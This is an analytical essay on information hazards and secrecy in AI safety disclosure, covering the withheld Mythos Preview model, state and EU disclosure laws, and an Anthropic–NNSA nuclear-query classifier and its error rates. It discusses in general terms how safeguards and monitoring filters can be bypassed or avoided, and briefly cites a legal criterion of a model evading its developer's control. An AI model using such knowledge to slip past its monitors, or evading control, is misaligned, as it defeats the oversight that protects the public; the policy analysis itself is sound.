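# Information hazards and secrecy as limits on public deliberation about AI safety

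## What is withheld about AI safety and why a public might need it

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Companies that build advanced AI systems, and the laboratories and government bodies that test them, hold information that can pose this risk, including test results on what a model could help a criminal do, descriptions of its defences, and known ways around them. They publish only some of it. Decisions based on this information, above all whether and on what terms to release a model, affect people who never see the evidence. Some writers would restrict the evidence to vetted experts, while others would publish nearly all of it. Intermediate proposals include letting the public set the rules for secrecy, giving ordinary citizens clearance to see the secrets, and relying on independent evaluators who report what they find.

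In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its AI model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because, it said, the model was too good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. It gave access to around 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair their own products first. Anthropic said it could describe little of what the model had found, because over 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed and it thought disclosing their details would be irresponsible.

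*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie, credits Anthropic with trying to act responsibly but complains that the public had very little information with which to judge its decision. Anthropic had reported the model's successes, such as 181 usable attacks built from flaws in Firefox, compared with two by its previous flagship model. It had not said how often the model raised a false alarm. Schneier and Lie argue that without that figure, outsiders could not tell whether the examples were typical, or whether the model still needed skilled people to sort its good results from its bad ones. They asked for aggregate performance figures, independent audits and funded access for researchers, but not for the flaws themselves.

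Part of that has since been published. Anthropic (2026), a public dashboard dated 2 November 2026, shows that the company had reported 5,087 flaws to software maintainers and that, as far as it knew, 629 had been patched. Outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed. But Mythos Preview and other Claude models had produced nearly 38,000 candidates, and the confirmation rate doesn't show how reliable the unreviewed majority is.

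### How true information does harm

The usual definition of an information hazard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He left aside how common such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of the same information, so calling something an information hazard does not imply that anyone should suppress it.

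Bostrom sorted hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and four of his forms matter for AI. A data hazard lies in specific details. For example, a burglar who knows when a family will leave for its holiday has most of what he needs. An idea hazard can arise from a general idea alone. A child who hears that someone once reached the biscuits on the top shelf will work out alone how to use a chair to get them. Bostrom notes that merely showing that something is possible sometimes encourages others to try it, and he gives the nuclear bomb as an example.

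An attention hazard arises when someone points to a danger, even if the facts were already available. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A template hazard arises when people can copy conduct or methods they have seen without written instructions, as when a firm copies a rival's way of organising its work, or an author who reads too much bad prose begins to write it.

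The attention hazard extends the case for secrecy further than the other three, because it applies even to facts already in print. Someone who wants to do damage has to search among many methods, and a society that debates its worst weaknesses in public shortens that search. The same reasoning also counts against clumsy secrecy, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may infer that it is worth having.

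### Findings, defences and routes to misuse

What a developer might withhold about an AI system falls into three kinds, and the case for secrecy differs between them.

A dangerous-capability finding is a test result about the serious harm a system could cause or help someone cause. Some of these findings come from uplift studies. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe an uplift study as a test of how much a system helps its users with a task compared with people who lack access to it. They think a company or country may have good reason to tell even its rivals that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, so that others can prepare. But they call methods for eliciting more dangerous behaviour from a system potentially sensitive.

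Security measures are defences such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of users, and controls on who can access the files that make up the model. A developer can describe these in outline without revealing enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic (2026) keeps a list on its safety policy web page, dated October 2024, of the protections it was then planning. The list names types of control, such as requiring more than one person to authorise access to the model's files. The company explained that it left out details to avoid weakening its defences.

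A misuse pathway is a particular way a person could use a system to cause harm. It combines a capability with a method and often with a gap in the defences. Information about a pathway is often dangerous because of the same details that make it useful.

Developers have tried to turn such distinctions into rules. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, proposes how widely to share the results of tests for biological risk. Evaluators would publish their main findings in general terms, including the level of risk before and after safeguards. They would share full descriptions of a threat only within trusted networks. They would disclose a specific weakness in a model only to those who must act on it, until the weakness is fixed or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

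How much the scheme discloses depends on what the tests show. The Forum thinks even a general finding may be too sensitive to publish if it would confirm a new biological threat. It accepts that researchers may release little beyond the overall level of risk when a model crosses a danger threshold. It also reports that some experts think a claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous calls for more openness than usual. There is a sound reason to disclose more about harmless models, since they give an attacker nothing to exploit, but the public would then have the least evidence about the dangerous models, where it would most want it.

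Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* tells evaluators to be as open as possible by default, whereas the Forum would widen circulation only when there is high confidence that no hazard follows. Both would still withhold much the same material: test questions with weapons content, and records of how testers got past a model's safeguards. The two defaults would lead to different decisions mainly in doubtful cases, of which there are many. The Canadian government's guidance also asks evaluators who withhold a dataset to explain how they built and validated it.

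An organization can also publish the existence of a finding while withholding its content. Anthropic posts a digital fingerprint of each software flaw on its dashboard before telling the software's maintainers, so readers always know that something is being withheld and roughly how much. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw, and anyone can check that the details match the fingerprint.

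### Four reasons for keeping something back

Bostrom's definition of information hazards covers more than the harms that could justify secrecy in the public interest. It includes the risk that a rival obtains a firm's intellectual property or that embarrassing facts come out. By this definition, a company that hides a botched test is managing an information hazard. So when a developer cites information hazards as its reason for secrecy, it matters who would be harmed by disclosure.

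The hazard reason, in the narrower sense, is that publication would help someone harm the public. Commercial secrecy protects methods and designs from competitors. Legal caution covers export controls, national security rules, contracts with third parties and the privacy of individuals. Embarrassment is the wish to conceal weak testing or a poor decision. This last reason has some merit. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, which found that publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings stifled dissent and seemed to lower the quality of debate.

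Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, gives four grounds for redacting passages from a risk report before publication: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company does not present this list as complete. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that the justifications will often be very general.

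Several of these reasons can apply to the same information. The Frontier Model Forum would keep private the data that developers use to make a model better at a biological test, citing the risk of misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards. Even if someone showed that the data were useless to an attacker, the commercial reason would remain and the data would stay private. An outsider who sees only that something is missing, or a one-line explanation of why, cannot tell which reason was decisive. Bostrom himself advises anyone considering restrictions on information to remember that such policies have often served special interests.

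A fifth reason for secrecy is to keep tests useful as evidence. The Canadian guidance recommends withholding even harmless test questions because developers may train later models on anything public, after which the test measures very little.

Organisations that withhold information as hazardous do not always firmly believe that publishing it would do harm. *Managing risks of our own work*, an older post by an organisation that tests AI agents, explains that staff removed detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses from what they published, even though their best guess was that a fuller version would have lowered the overall risk. They did not rule out publishing the details later, and they invited safety researchers to ask for more. This caution may well have been prudent, since publication cannot be undone.

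### What a public would be deciding

In public deliberation, the people whom a decision affects, or others on their behalf, exchange reasons about it in the light of evidence before anyone decides. It involves more than an opinion poll, which records what people already think. It can take place in parliaments, in the press, at public hearings or in a minipublic, which is a group of ordinary citizens, usually drawn by lot, who study a question, hear witnesses and deliver a judgement.

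Many choices in AI are too technical or too small to need public deliberation. Three are harder to leave to experts: whether to release a particular model and to whom, how much risk to accept in return for what such models offer, and who must check the developer's claims. Expertise is relevant to all three, but knowing how likely a harm is does not settle whether the benefit is worth it or who should bear the loss. Schneier and Lie give the example of Mythos Preview. One company chose which parts of the world's infrastructure would get help first, and if it overlooks something in the software of a hospital or a power grid, the harm falls on people who had no say.

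Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying it out, have the final say in most cases on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. The public sees the reasoning afterwards, with redactions, subject to any disclosure the law requires. Anthropic's definition of a "significantly redacted" report is a useful test of when redaction defeats the purpose of publishing. A report meets it if the cuts remove information important to judging the overall risk, so that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions. The public then has little basis for judging the report beyond how much it trusts the company.

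### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. Each year, 200 novices each make one attempt at a harmful task. Without an AI model, 5% of them succeed, and a new model's help would raise that to 15%. The developer has built a safeguard that blocks this help in 90% of attempts, leaving anyone it blocks with the original 5% chance of success. The developer also knows one way around the safeguard.

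A citizen would not need all of this for every decision.

| Decision | What a citizen would need | What a citizen could perhaps do without |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release the model | The 200 attempts; the 5% and the 15%; the 90%; the fact that a way round exists, and how hard it is to find | How the way round works |
| How much risk to accept | The 200 attempts and the 5% who succeed already; how bad one success would be; what good the model does | The 90% and the way round, which show whether this model keeps within a limit and not where the limit should lie |
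| Who must check | Who produced the figures; the fact that the developer knows of a weakness that outsiders do not | The exact percentages |

The 15% and the 90% have to appear separately. Someone who hears only the first will think the model is far more dangerous than it is with the safeguard in place, and someone who hears only the second can't tell how dangerous it would be without the safeguard. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) makes this argument about real models, and its survey of companies' safety reporting found that they rarely gave results both with and without safeguards.

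The right-hand column is only a first guess. A citizen who doubts the 90% figure will want to know which attacks the developer tested, how many, and how skilled the attackers were. Each answer makes the figure easier to believe but also reveals a little more about the method.

The existence of the way round the safeguard is difficult both to withhold and to disclose. Suppose the government puts the release to a minipublic. If the developer keeps quiet, the members cannot judge the release, because they will think the safeguard is stronger than the developer knows it to be, and anything they approve will be less safe than they believe. If the developer tells them in open session, the 200 can listen too, and some of them will learn that a search is likely to succeed. That is an idea hazard even if nobody describes the method, and it may increase the danger the members have met to judge. The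 case does not yet include the numbers needed to estimate how many more would then succeed.

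## What companies and governments disclose about dangerous AI in 2026

The developer in the invented case must decide whom to tell about the weakness in its safeguard, but developers of the largest real models no longer make such decisions entirely alone. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish some information about the catastrophic risks of each new model they release. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Under a voluntary code in the European Union, companies give a much fuller account, mostly to a regulator. The three laws and the code all let companies cut material from what they publish. They differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company sees the full text.

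### California: redactions and summaries

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The act, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a "frontier model", one that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework that describes how they identify and handle catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include this report in the model's system card, the long document that developers usually publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards.

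A developer may redact these documents only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with the law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the full text for five years. These explanations should make it easier to tell a hazard from a commercial secret, but the redaction clause doesn't assign anyone to check the redactions. An investigator could ask for the full text later, and until someone does, the developer decides which redactions are necessary.

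Developers probably leave out more information by summarizing than by redacting. The law requires summaries of risk assessments, and developers have to describe and justify only their redactions. Leaving a test result out of a summary is not a redaction, so on the wording of the statute the developer doesn't have to explain it. Readers may also never learn that the result existed, whereas a redaction would show them that something had been removed.

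Even if the harmful task in the invented case is grave enough for the law to apply, the statute does not require the developer to publish the 5%, the 15% or the 90%. The developer could write that it tested the model, found a serious capability and judged its safeguards adequate. Publishing the 90% on its own might be riskier for the company. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the 90% alone comes close to one if the developer knows a way around the safeguard. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Even so, this transparency law might have the perverse effect of leading a cautious lawyer to prefer a vague sentence to an exact figure.

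The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. It covers only single incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers and supervises it throughout, the attack doesn't clearly meet any of these three conditions. Yet Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of that sort of danger. On a plain reading, a company could meet its duty to summarise catastrophic risks while writing very little about such attacks.

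Models that a company keeps for its own use are the least visible. The transparency report is due only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for a purpose other than development or evaluation. (The limited release of Mythos Preview seems to count.) Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so the public learns about these assessments only if the company volunteers the information.

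California also exempts companies' reports of serious safety incidents from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will report anonymised, aggregated information about these incidents each year to the legislature and the governor, again leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment that replaced most of it, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The redaction clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word, with the same grounds for redaction, duty to explain and five-year retention period. Reports on internal use go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and are exempt from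 freedom-of-information requests, even if the office passes them to another part of government.

The New York text is more explicit about the consequences of redacting too much. If a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private individuals can't sue under the act. Someone who suspects that a redaction hides a botched test can complain to the attorney general, who may or may not pursue the complaint.

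New York also lets its officials disclose more than California does. From 2028, the new office will send annual reports to the governor and legislative leaders. These may include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, within the usual limits on trade secrets and security. How much the reports reveal will depend on how much the office learns, since it too receives only summaries about internal risks.

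Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says California and New York have no equivalent requirement. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

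The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the act. It may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, take no copies or limit note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions".

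The audit covers compliance with the section of the act that contains the redaction rule. An auditor could therefore compare the full and published versions of a document and report any redaction that lacked proper grounds. No other American provision gives an outsider this job so directly. But the act requires the auditor to judge whether the company has obeyed the law and followed its own framework, not whether the risk is worth taking, so a company could pass with a framework that accepts a great deal of risk.

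The state sees less than the auditor. The developer sends the redacted report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, who are entitled only to a redacted version if they ask for access. The act exempts any unredacted copy the state obtains from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one, but the audit provisions don't require a company to provide it. In effect, Illinois is trusting a private firm that the developer selects and pays. Financial auditing works in much the same way, and its record gives some grounds for both confidence and worry.

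### The European Union: full reports for the regulator

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, a group the European Commission describes as small. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

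Signatories write two main documents. One is a framework for managing risk, like those the American states require. The other is a Model Report, which is due by the time a model goes on the market and covers much more than a California transparency report. The code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the report to justify in detail why the company considers the model's risks acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the company decided to go ahead. The developer in the invented case could hardly complete such a report honestly without mentioning the way around its safeguard.

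Both documents go to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The office receives the framework unredacted and the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires. If a finding about nuclear weapons is classified in the United States, an American company may have to remove it from the report, and the office would then judge the model without it.

Companies must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, but the summary must still describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level. The publication clause doesn't require companies to mark or explain removals, so a European reader may be told less about what is missing than a Californian. Companies need not publish a summary for a model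 that counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code's test. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers, by contrast, tend to favour disclosing the most about harmless models.

An unredacted report protects the public only if the regulator can examine it properly. In a mid-2025 statement issued with the final text, the independent experts who led the chapter's drafting praised the AI Office's staff but said they were few. They supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and complained that nobody had the job of following frontier AI development. The office may have grown since then. The code also gives independent evaluators some access to models and limits how long a company can delay their findings.

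### What companies publish under their own policies

Companies often publish more than the law requires. For example, no statute required Anthropic to publish its figures on Mythos Preview's attacks. But a company that publishes voluntarily also chooses which figures to release, which was the basis of Schneier and Lie's complaint.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes some of this voluntary disclosure routine. Version 3 introduced Risk Reports, in which the company argues that its models' risks are under control. According to AI for Less Suffering, a website that quotes the company's announcement, Anthropic plans to publish the reports every three to six months "with some redactions". External reviewers would see the reports with few or no redactions and publicly review the company's reasoning and decisions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management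 that elects some of the company's directors, has been able to request such a review. The trust also has the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

On paper, this is a better check than the Illinois audit in two respects. The reviewers examine whether the argument about risk is sound, and someone other than the company's managers has a say in choosing them. But Anthropic can change the arrangement. By 8 July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, two versions after the one that gave the trust this role ten weeks earlier.

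State law makes such changes more visible but does not prevent them. A large developer that materially alters its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's attorney general will also be able to seek penalties against a company that breaks its own framework. This gives some legal force to promises that were once voluntary, as long as they remain in the framework, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

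OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version commits the company to publishing test results for major releases, but allows it to redact or summarise them where necessary, for example to protect safety or intellectual property. The clause treats redacting and summarising as equivalent, whereas California requires companies to explain only redactions.

### The nuclear-query classifier

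Some safeguards depend on knowledge that even the company is not allowed to have in full. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, an automatic filter that sorts text into categories, to flag conversations in which someone might be trying to develop a nuclear weapon. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the two had been working together for over a year on how to deploy Anthropic's Claude models safely in top-secret settings.

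Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the partners built the classifier without showing each other everything they knew. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous material out of Claude in a secure environment. The agency then listed warning signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic, which used it to build the classifier.

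Testing was also difficult because the NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. So Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the filter and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* cites a company spokesperson as saying there were more than 300 artificial prompts. The European code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as an example of a test method, so regulators will probably see more results of this kind.

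Anthropic reported that in the test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Press coverage led with the overall accuracy, rounded to 96%, which is the least informative figure because it depends on the mix of prompts. If only one conversation in a thousand were harmful, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

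Readers can work out the share of harmful prompts in the test from the published figures. The classifier's only errors were missed harmful prompts. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of all test prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). If the test had close to 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless.

A classifier's clean score on 80 harmless prompts is weak evidence that false alarms will be rare. One that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about 45% of the time. At that rate, if 100 out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were harmful (these numbers are invented), the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the rest, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

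Once in use, the filter raised false alarms when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, flagging some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic found that a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly recognised them as harmless. Anthropic also reports that the filter caught deliberately worrying prompts sent by its own testers, who did not know it was running. However, prompts that testers write to look dangerous may be easier to catch than those of someone trying to avoid notice.

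Anthropic gives exact figures for the nuclear classifier's performance on an artificial test, but for real conversations it gives only conclusions, mainly that the classifier "works well". It doesn't publish an error rate for real conversations or the number of flags, and it describes the share of traffic it monitors only as "a percentage". It also doesn't publish the warning signs, the test prompts or what the NNSA's staff found in their year of testing.

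Some of the reasons for withholding these things are probably better than others. A weapons-builder could use a list of warning signs to learn what to avoid writing, and the share of traffic monitored to estimate his chances of being watched. It is harder to see who could misuse the proportion of flags that were false alarms. That figure would not identify users or reveal anything about weapons, and the public could learn much more from it than from the 96% about how well the filter works.

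Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, doubts that the safeguard does anything. She calls Anthropic's promise "security theater", according to the summary of her view in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. One possible reply is that a model might piece together something dangerous from public sources. The NNSA's tests may well have helped establish whether Claude can do this.

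The public can't settle the dispute because it has not seen the results of those tests. If the NNSA's staff got nothing dangerous out of Claude, Khlaaf's objection is strong and the classifier is a precaution against a problem that had not yet appeared. If they did get something, the classifier is worth having, but the agency would be very unlikely to publish the finding. Anthropic's account fits either result. Other AI companies may learn somewhat more, since Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum.

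### Who sees what

The table combines the legal rules with Anthropic's own practice. The EU entries apply to companies that have signed the safety chapter, and the entries for Illinois auditors apply from 2028.

| Type of information | Who sees it in full | Who sees a summary or a redacted version | Who sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's framework for managing risk | The company; the EU AI Office; Illinois auditors | The public, where the company has made cuts | No one |
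| The case for releasing a model despite its risks | The company; the EU AI Office, apart from anything that national security law removes | The public | No one, except that the EU code requires no public summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models | The company | State offices in California, New York and Illinois | The public |
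| The Illinois audit report | The company and its auditor | The public; the state's agency and attorney general | No one |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic; external reviewers, perhaps with minimal redactions | The public | No one |
| Classified knowledge about nuclear weapons | Officials with clearance, where their work requires it | Anthropic, through the list of warning signs | The public |
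| The list of warning signs behind the classifier | The NNSA; Anthropic's staff who built the filter | The public, as a description of its purpose | No one |
| The classifier's record on real conversations | Anthropic | The public, in words and examples without error rates | No one |

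## The case for leaving secret evidence to cleared experts and officials

The American state laws and the European code leave the fullest evidence about a dangerous model with a small group and give everyone else a summary. Some people would go further and let the small group make the decision as well. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A sound decision about a dangerous AI system depends on the evidence of what the system can do and how well its defences work.
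2. Some of that evidence raises the risk if it spreads.
3. Experts and officials with clearance (official permission to see secrets, given after vetting) can study the evidence without spreading it. The general public can't.
4. Therefore only the cleared experts and officials should decide.

In the invented case, a dozen cleared officials could replace the minipublic. They would hear about the safeguard's weakness in a closed session, and the 200 novices would not learn about it.

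But the conclusion follows from the first three premises only if people who have not seen the evidence can't decide well even when someone reliable tells them what it shows. Whether that is true depends partly on how much detail judging risk requires, and partly on what a person can reasonably believe on someone else's word.

### Taking an expert's word

Citizens already accept many conclusions on trust, though having to do so is a common complaint about secret evidence. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He argued that such beliefs can be rational, because a layman has good reason to believe a claim if an expert has good evidence for it and the layman has good reason to think the expert has done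 the necessary work.

The layman's reason for believing a claim is odd, because it concerns the expert and adds nothing to the case for the claim itself. The layman may not be able to follow the evidence. Hardwig suspected that he could never master the mathematics behind relativity, however long he tried, but he believed in relativity anyway. He thought that trying to "think for oneself" about everything, as Kant advised, would lead to crude and untested beliefs. In his view, a patient with a heart complaint should not read up on it and diagnose himself.

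The case for secrecy is much stronger if most people couldn't understand the evidence anyway. A citizen who isn't allowed to read a classified test of an AI model is not much worse off than one who is allowed to read it but can't understand it. Publishing the raw results would be of no use to most people and might give a few people dangerous information.

The layman still needs a good reason to trust the expert, and secrecy makes that reason harder to find. Hardwig's layman checks a cardiologist by asking other doctors. When the evidence is secret, only other cleared people can assess a cleared expert's work, and the same organisation may have chosen them all. Hardwig accepts that deference stops being rational when people cannot find out who the experts are. Defenders of secrecy can reply that governments should clear experts from rival institutions and let them criticise one another, which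 would preserve some of the checking.

Hardwig's argument also isn't enough to establish the conclusion. It covers only claims for which there is evidence, so it gives a citizen reason to trust experts about how likely a harm is, but not to let them choose how much of it she should put up with. If she can reasonably believe, on an expert's word, that a safeguard blocks 90% of attempts and has a known weakness, she can consider whether that is good enough without seeing the test.

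*Authority* (Willard, 1990) describes the resulting dilemma. Public decision-makers can't avoid relying on experts, and demanding that everyone master complex fields is no solution, but deference tends to close off debate. Secrecy probably closes it off sooner, because sceptics can't read the work they doubt.

### How many people can hold a secret

Gabriel Schoenfeld, who defends government secrecy in *Necessary Secrets* (2010), counts the Manhattan Project among the secrets that a democracy was right to keep. The project employed more than 100,000 people to build the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and few of them knew what they were making. A public debate about whether to build the bomb would have created an idea hazard, because Germany would have learned that American scientists thought it possible, even if the technical details were redacted.

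The example is persuasive partly because the circumstances were unusual. The country was at war with a known enemy, and the need to hide the bomb's existence would end when someone used it. Neither condition holds for an AI company that withholds test results in peacetime. Even in the Manhattan Project, secrecy kept the public from reconsidering the work. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recall the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who first kept the idea of a chain reaction to himself and then shared it because he feared a German bomb. He later left the project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. Citizens who might have agreed with him did not know the project existed.

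The paper's main argument gives another reason to keep the circle small. Suppose several people hold the same secret, and each will publish it if she thinks publication would do more good than harm. If publication would in fact be harmful, most of them will probably see that. But one person who is too optimistic is enough to release it. If *N* people judge independently, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is

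1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If 20 people hold a secret and each has an independent 5% chance of disclosing it by mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). With five holders the chance is about 23%, and with 100 it is over 99%. Nobody in this model is selfish or careless, so vetting people for good character would not remove the problem. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call it the unilateralist's curse.

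In the full model, *p* depends on how harmful publication would be. Each holder's estimate is the true value of publishing plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single holder wrongly concludes that publishing would do good about 16% of the time, and a group of four mistakenly discloses the secret about half the time. If the true value is −3, the chance of a mistaken disclosure is under 3% even with 20 holders. The curse is therefore strongest for secrets whose release would do moderate harm. It gives less reason to fear that well-meaning people will publish the most harmful secrets, although a single leak of one would do far more damage.

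The unilateralist's curse is also a poor argument for rule by experts in particular. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who share such a choice should not act alone, and could instead pool their reasons, defer to existing laws or institutions, or hold a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues even consider giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect. They acknowledge that consulting more people may mean sharing the information in dispute.

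The same arithmetic also gives a reason against secrecy when any one person can block publication. Suppose a harmless finding needs the approval of all 20 reviewers, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that the public never sees it is again 64%. The paper treats such vetoes as the same problem in reverse, so anyone who worries about leaks for this reason should also worry about long chains of approval.

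They also raise a case against their own rule of conforming to one's peers. The rule would have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because most of the others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They admit it is not clear that their rule would have done more good than harm in the past, though they suspect that people remember the successful rebels best. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this admission. But Ellsberg revealed how badly a war was going, whereas someone who leaks a way around an AI model's safeguards gives readers a method they can use. The record of political whistleblowers is therefore weak evidence about leaks of such methods.

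### Experts or elected officials

The phrase "cleared experts and officials" covers quite different forms of government. It can mean rule by experts, such as weapons scientists or a company's safety staff, who decide because they know most, or rule by elected officials, such as a president or a committee of legislators, who hear the secret evidence and decide because voters chose them. In the United States, members of Congress can see classified material because of their office, without the vetting their staff go through.

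Elected officials have a better claim than experts to decide for others. Voters routinely delegate decisions whose details they don't follow, and they can remove a representative whose decisions turn out badly. Secret evidence weakens this control but doesn't abolish it. If an official approves a dangerous model and no disaster follows, voters can't tell whether she was wise or lucky. She may not be sure either, because a legislator who reads classified test results can still be a layman in Hardwig's sense. If she simply adopts her advisers' conclusions, the experts are in effect making the decision.

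Legislators often pass a public law about secrecy, and appointed officials then apply it to particular cases that nobody else can see.

### The weapons at West Loch

The US Supreme Court considered such an arrangement in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). In the 1970s the Navy built 48 earth-covered ammunition stores at West Loch on Oahu, close to Honolulu's international airport and two military airports. The stores could hold nuclear weapons, but the Navy's regulations barred it from saying whether they did.

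The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of any major action they propose. The Navy had written only a shorter assessment, which did not mention nuclear weapons and found no significant effect. Local groups sued to get a full statement that covered the risk of a nuclear accident near three airports.

An appeals court tried to satisfy both sides by telling the Navy to publish a "hypothetical" statement describing the effects of storing nuclear weapons at West Loch without admitting any plan to store them. The Supreme Court rejected this. In its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court separated the duty to consider environmental effects from the duty to publish them. If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons there, it had to weigh the consequences in writing, even if no outsider could read the document.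 But only an actual proposal would trigger the duty to write a statement, and the Navy could not say whether it had made one. The Court concluded that the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny".

The duty therefore survived, but neither the public nor a court could find out whether the Navy had met it. The Court defended this result on democratic grounds. It reasoned that Congress had already balanced openness against secrecy by making publication subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified material, and that judges should not substitute a different balance. Anyone in Hawaii who disliked the rule could still campaign to change it.

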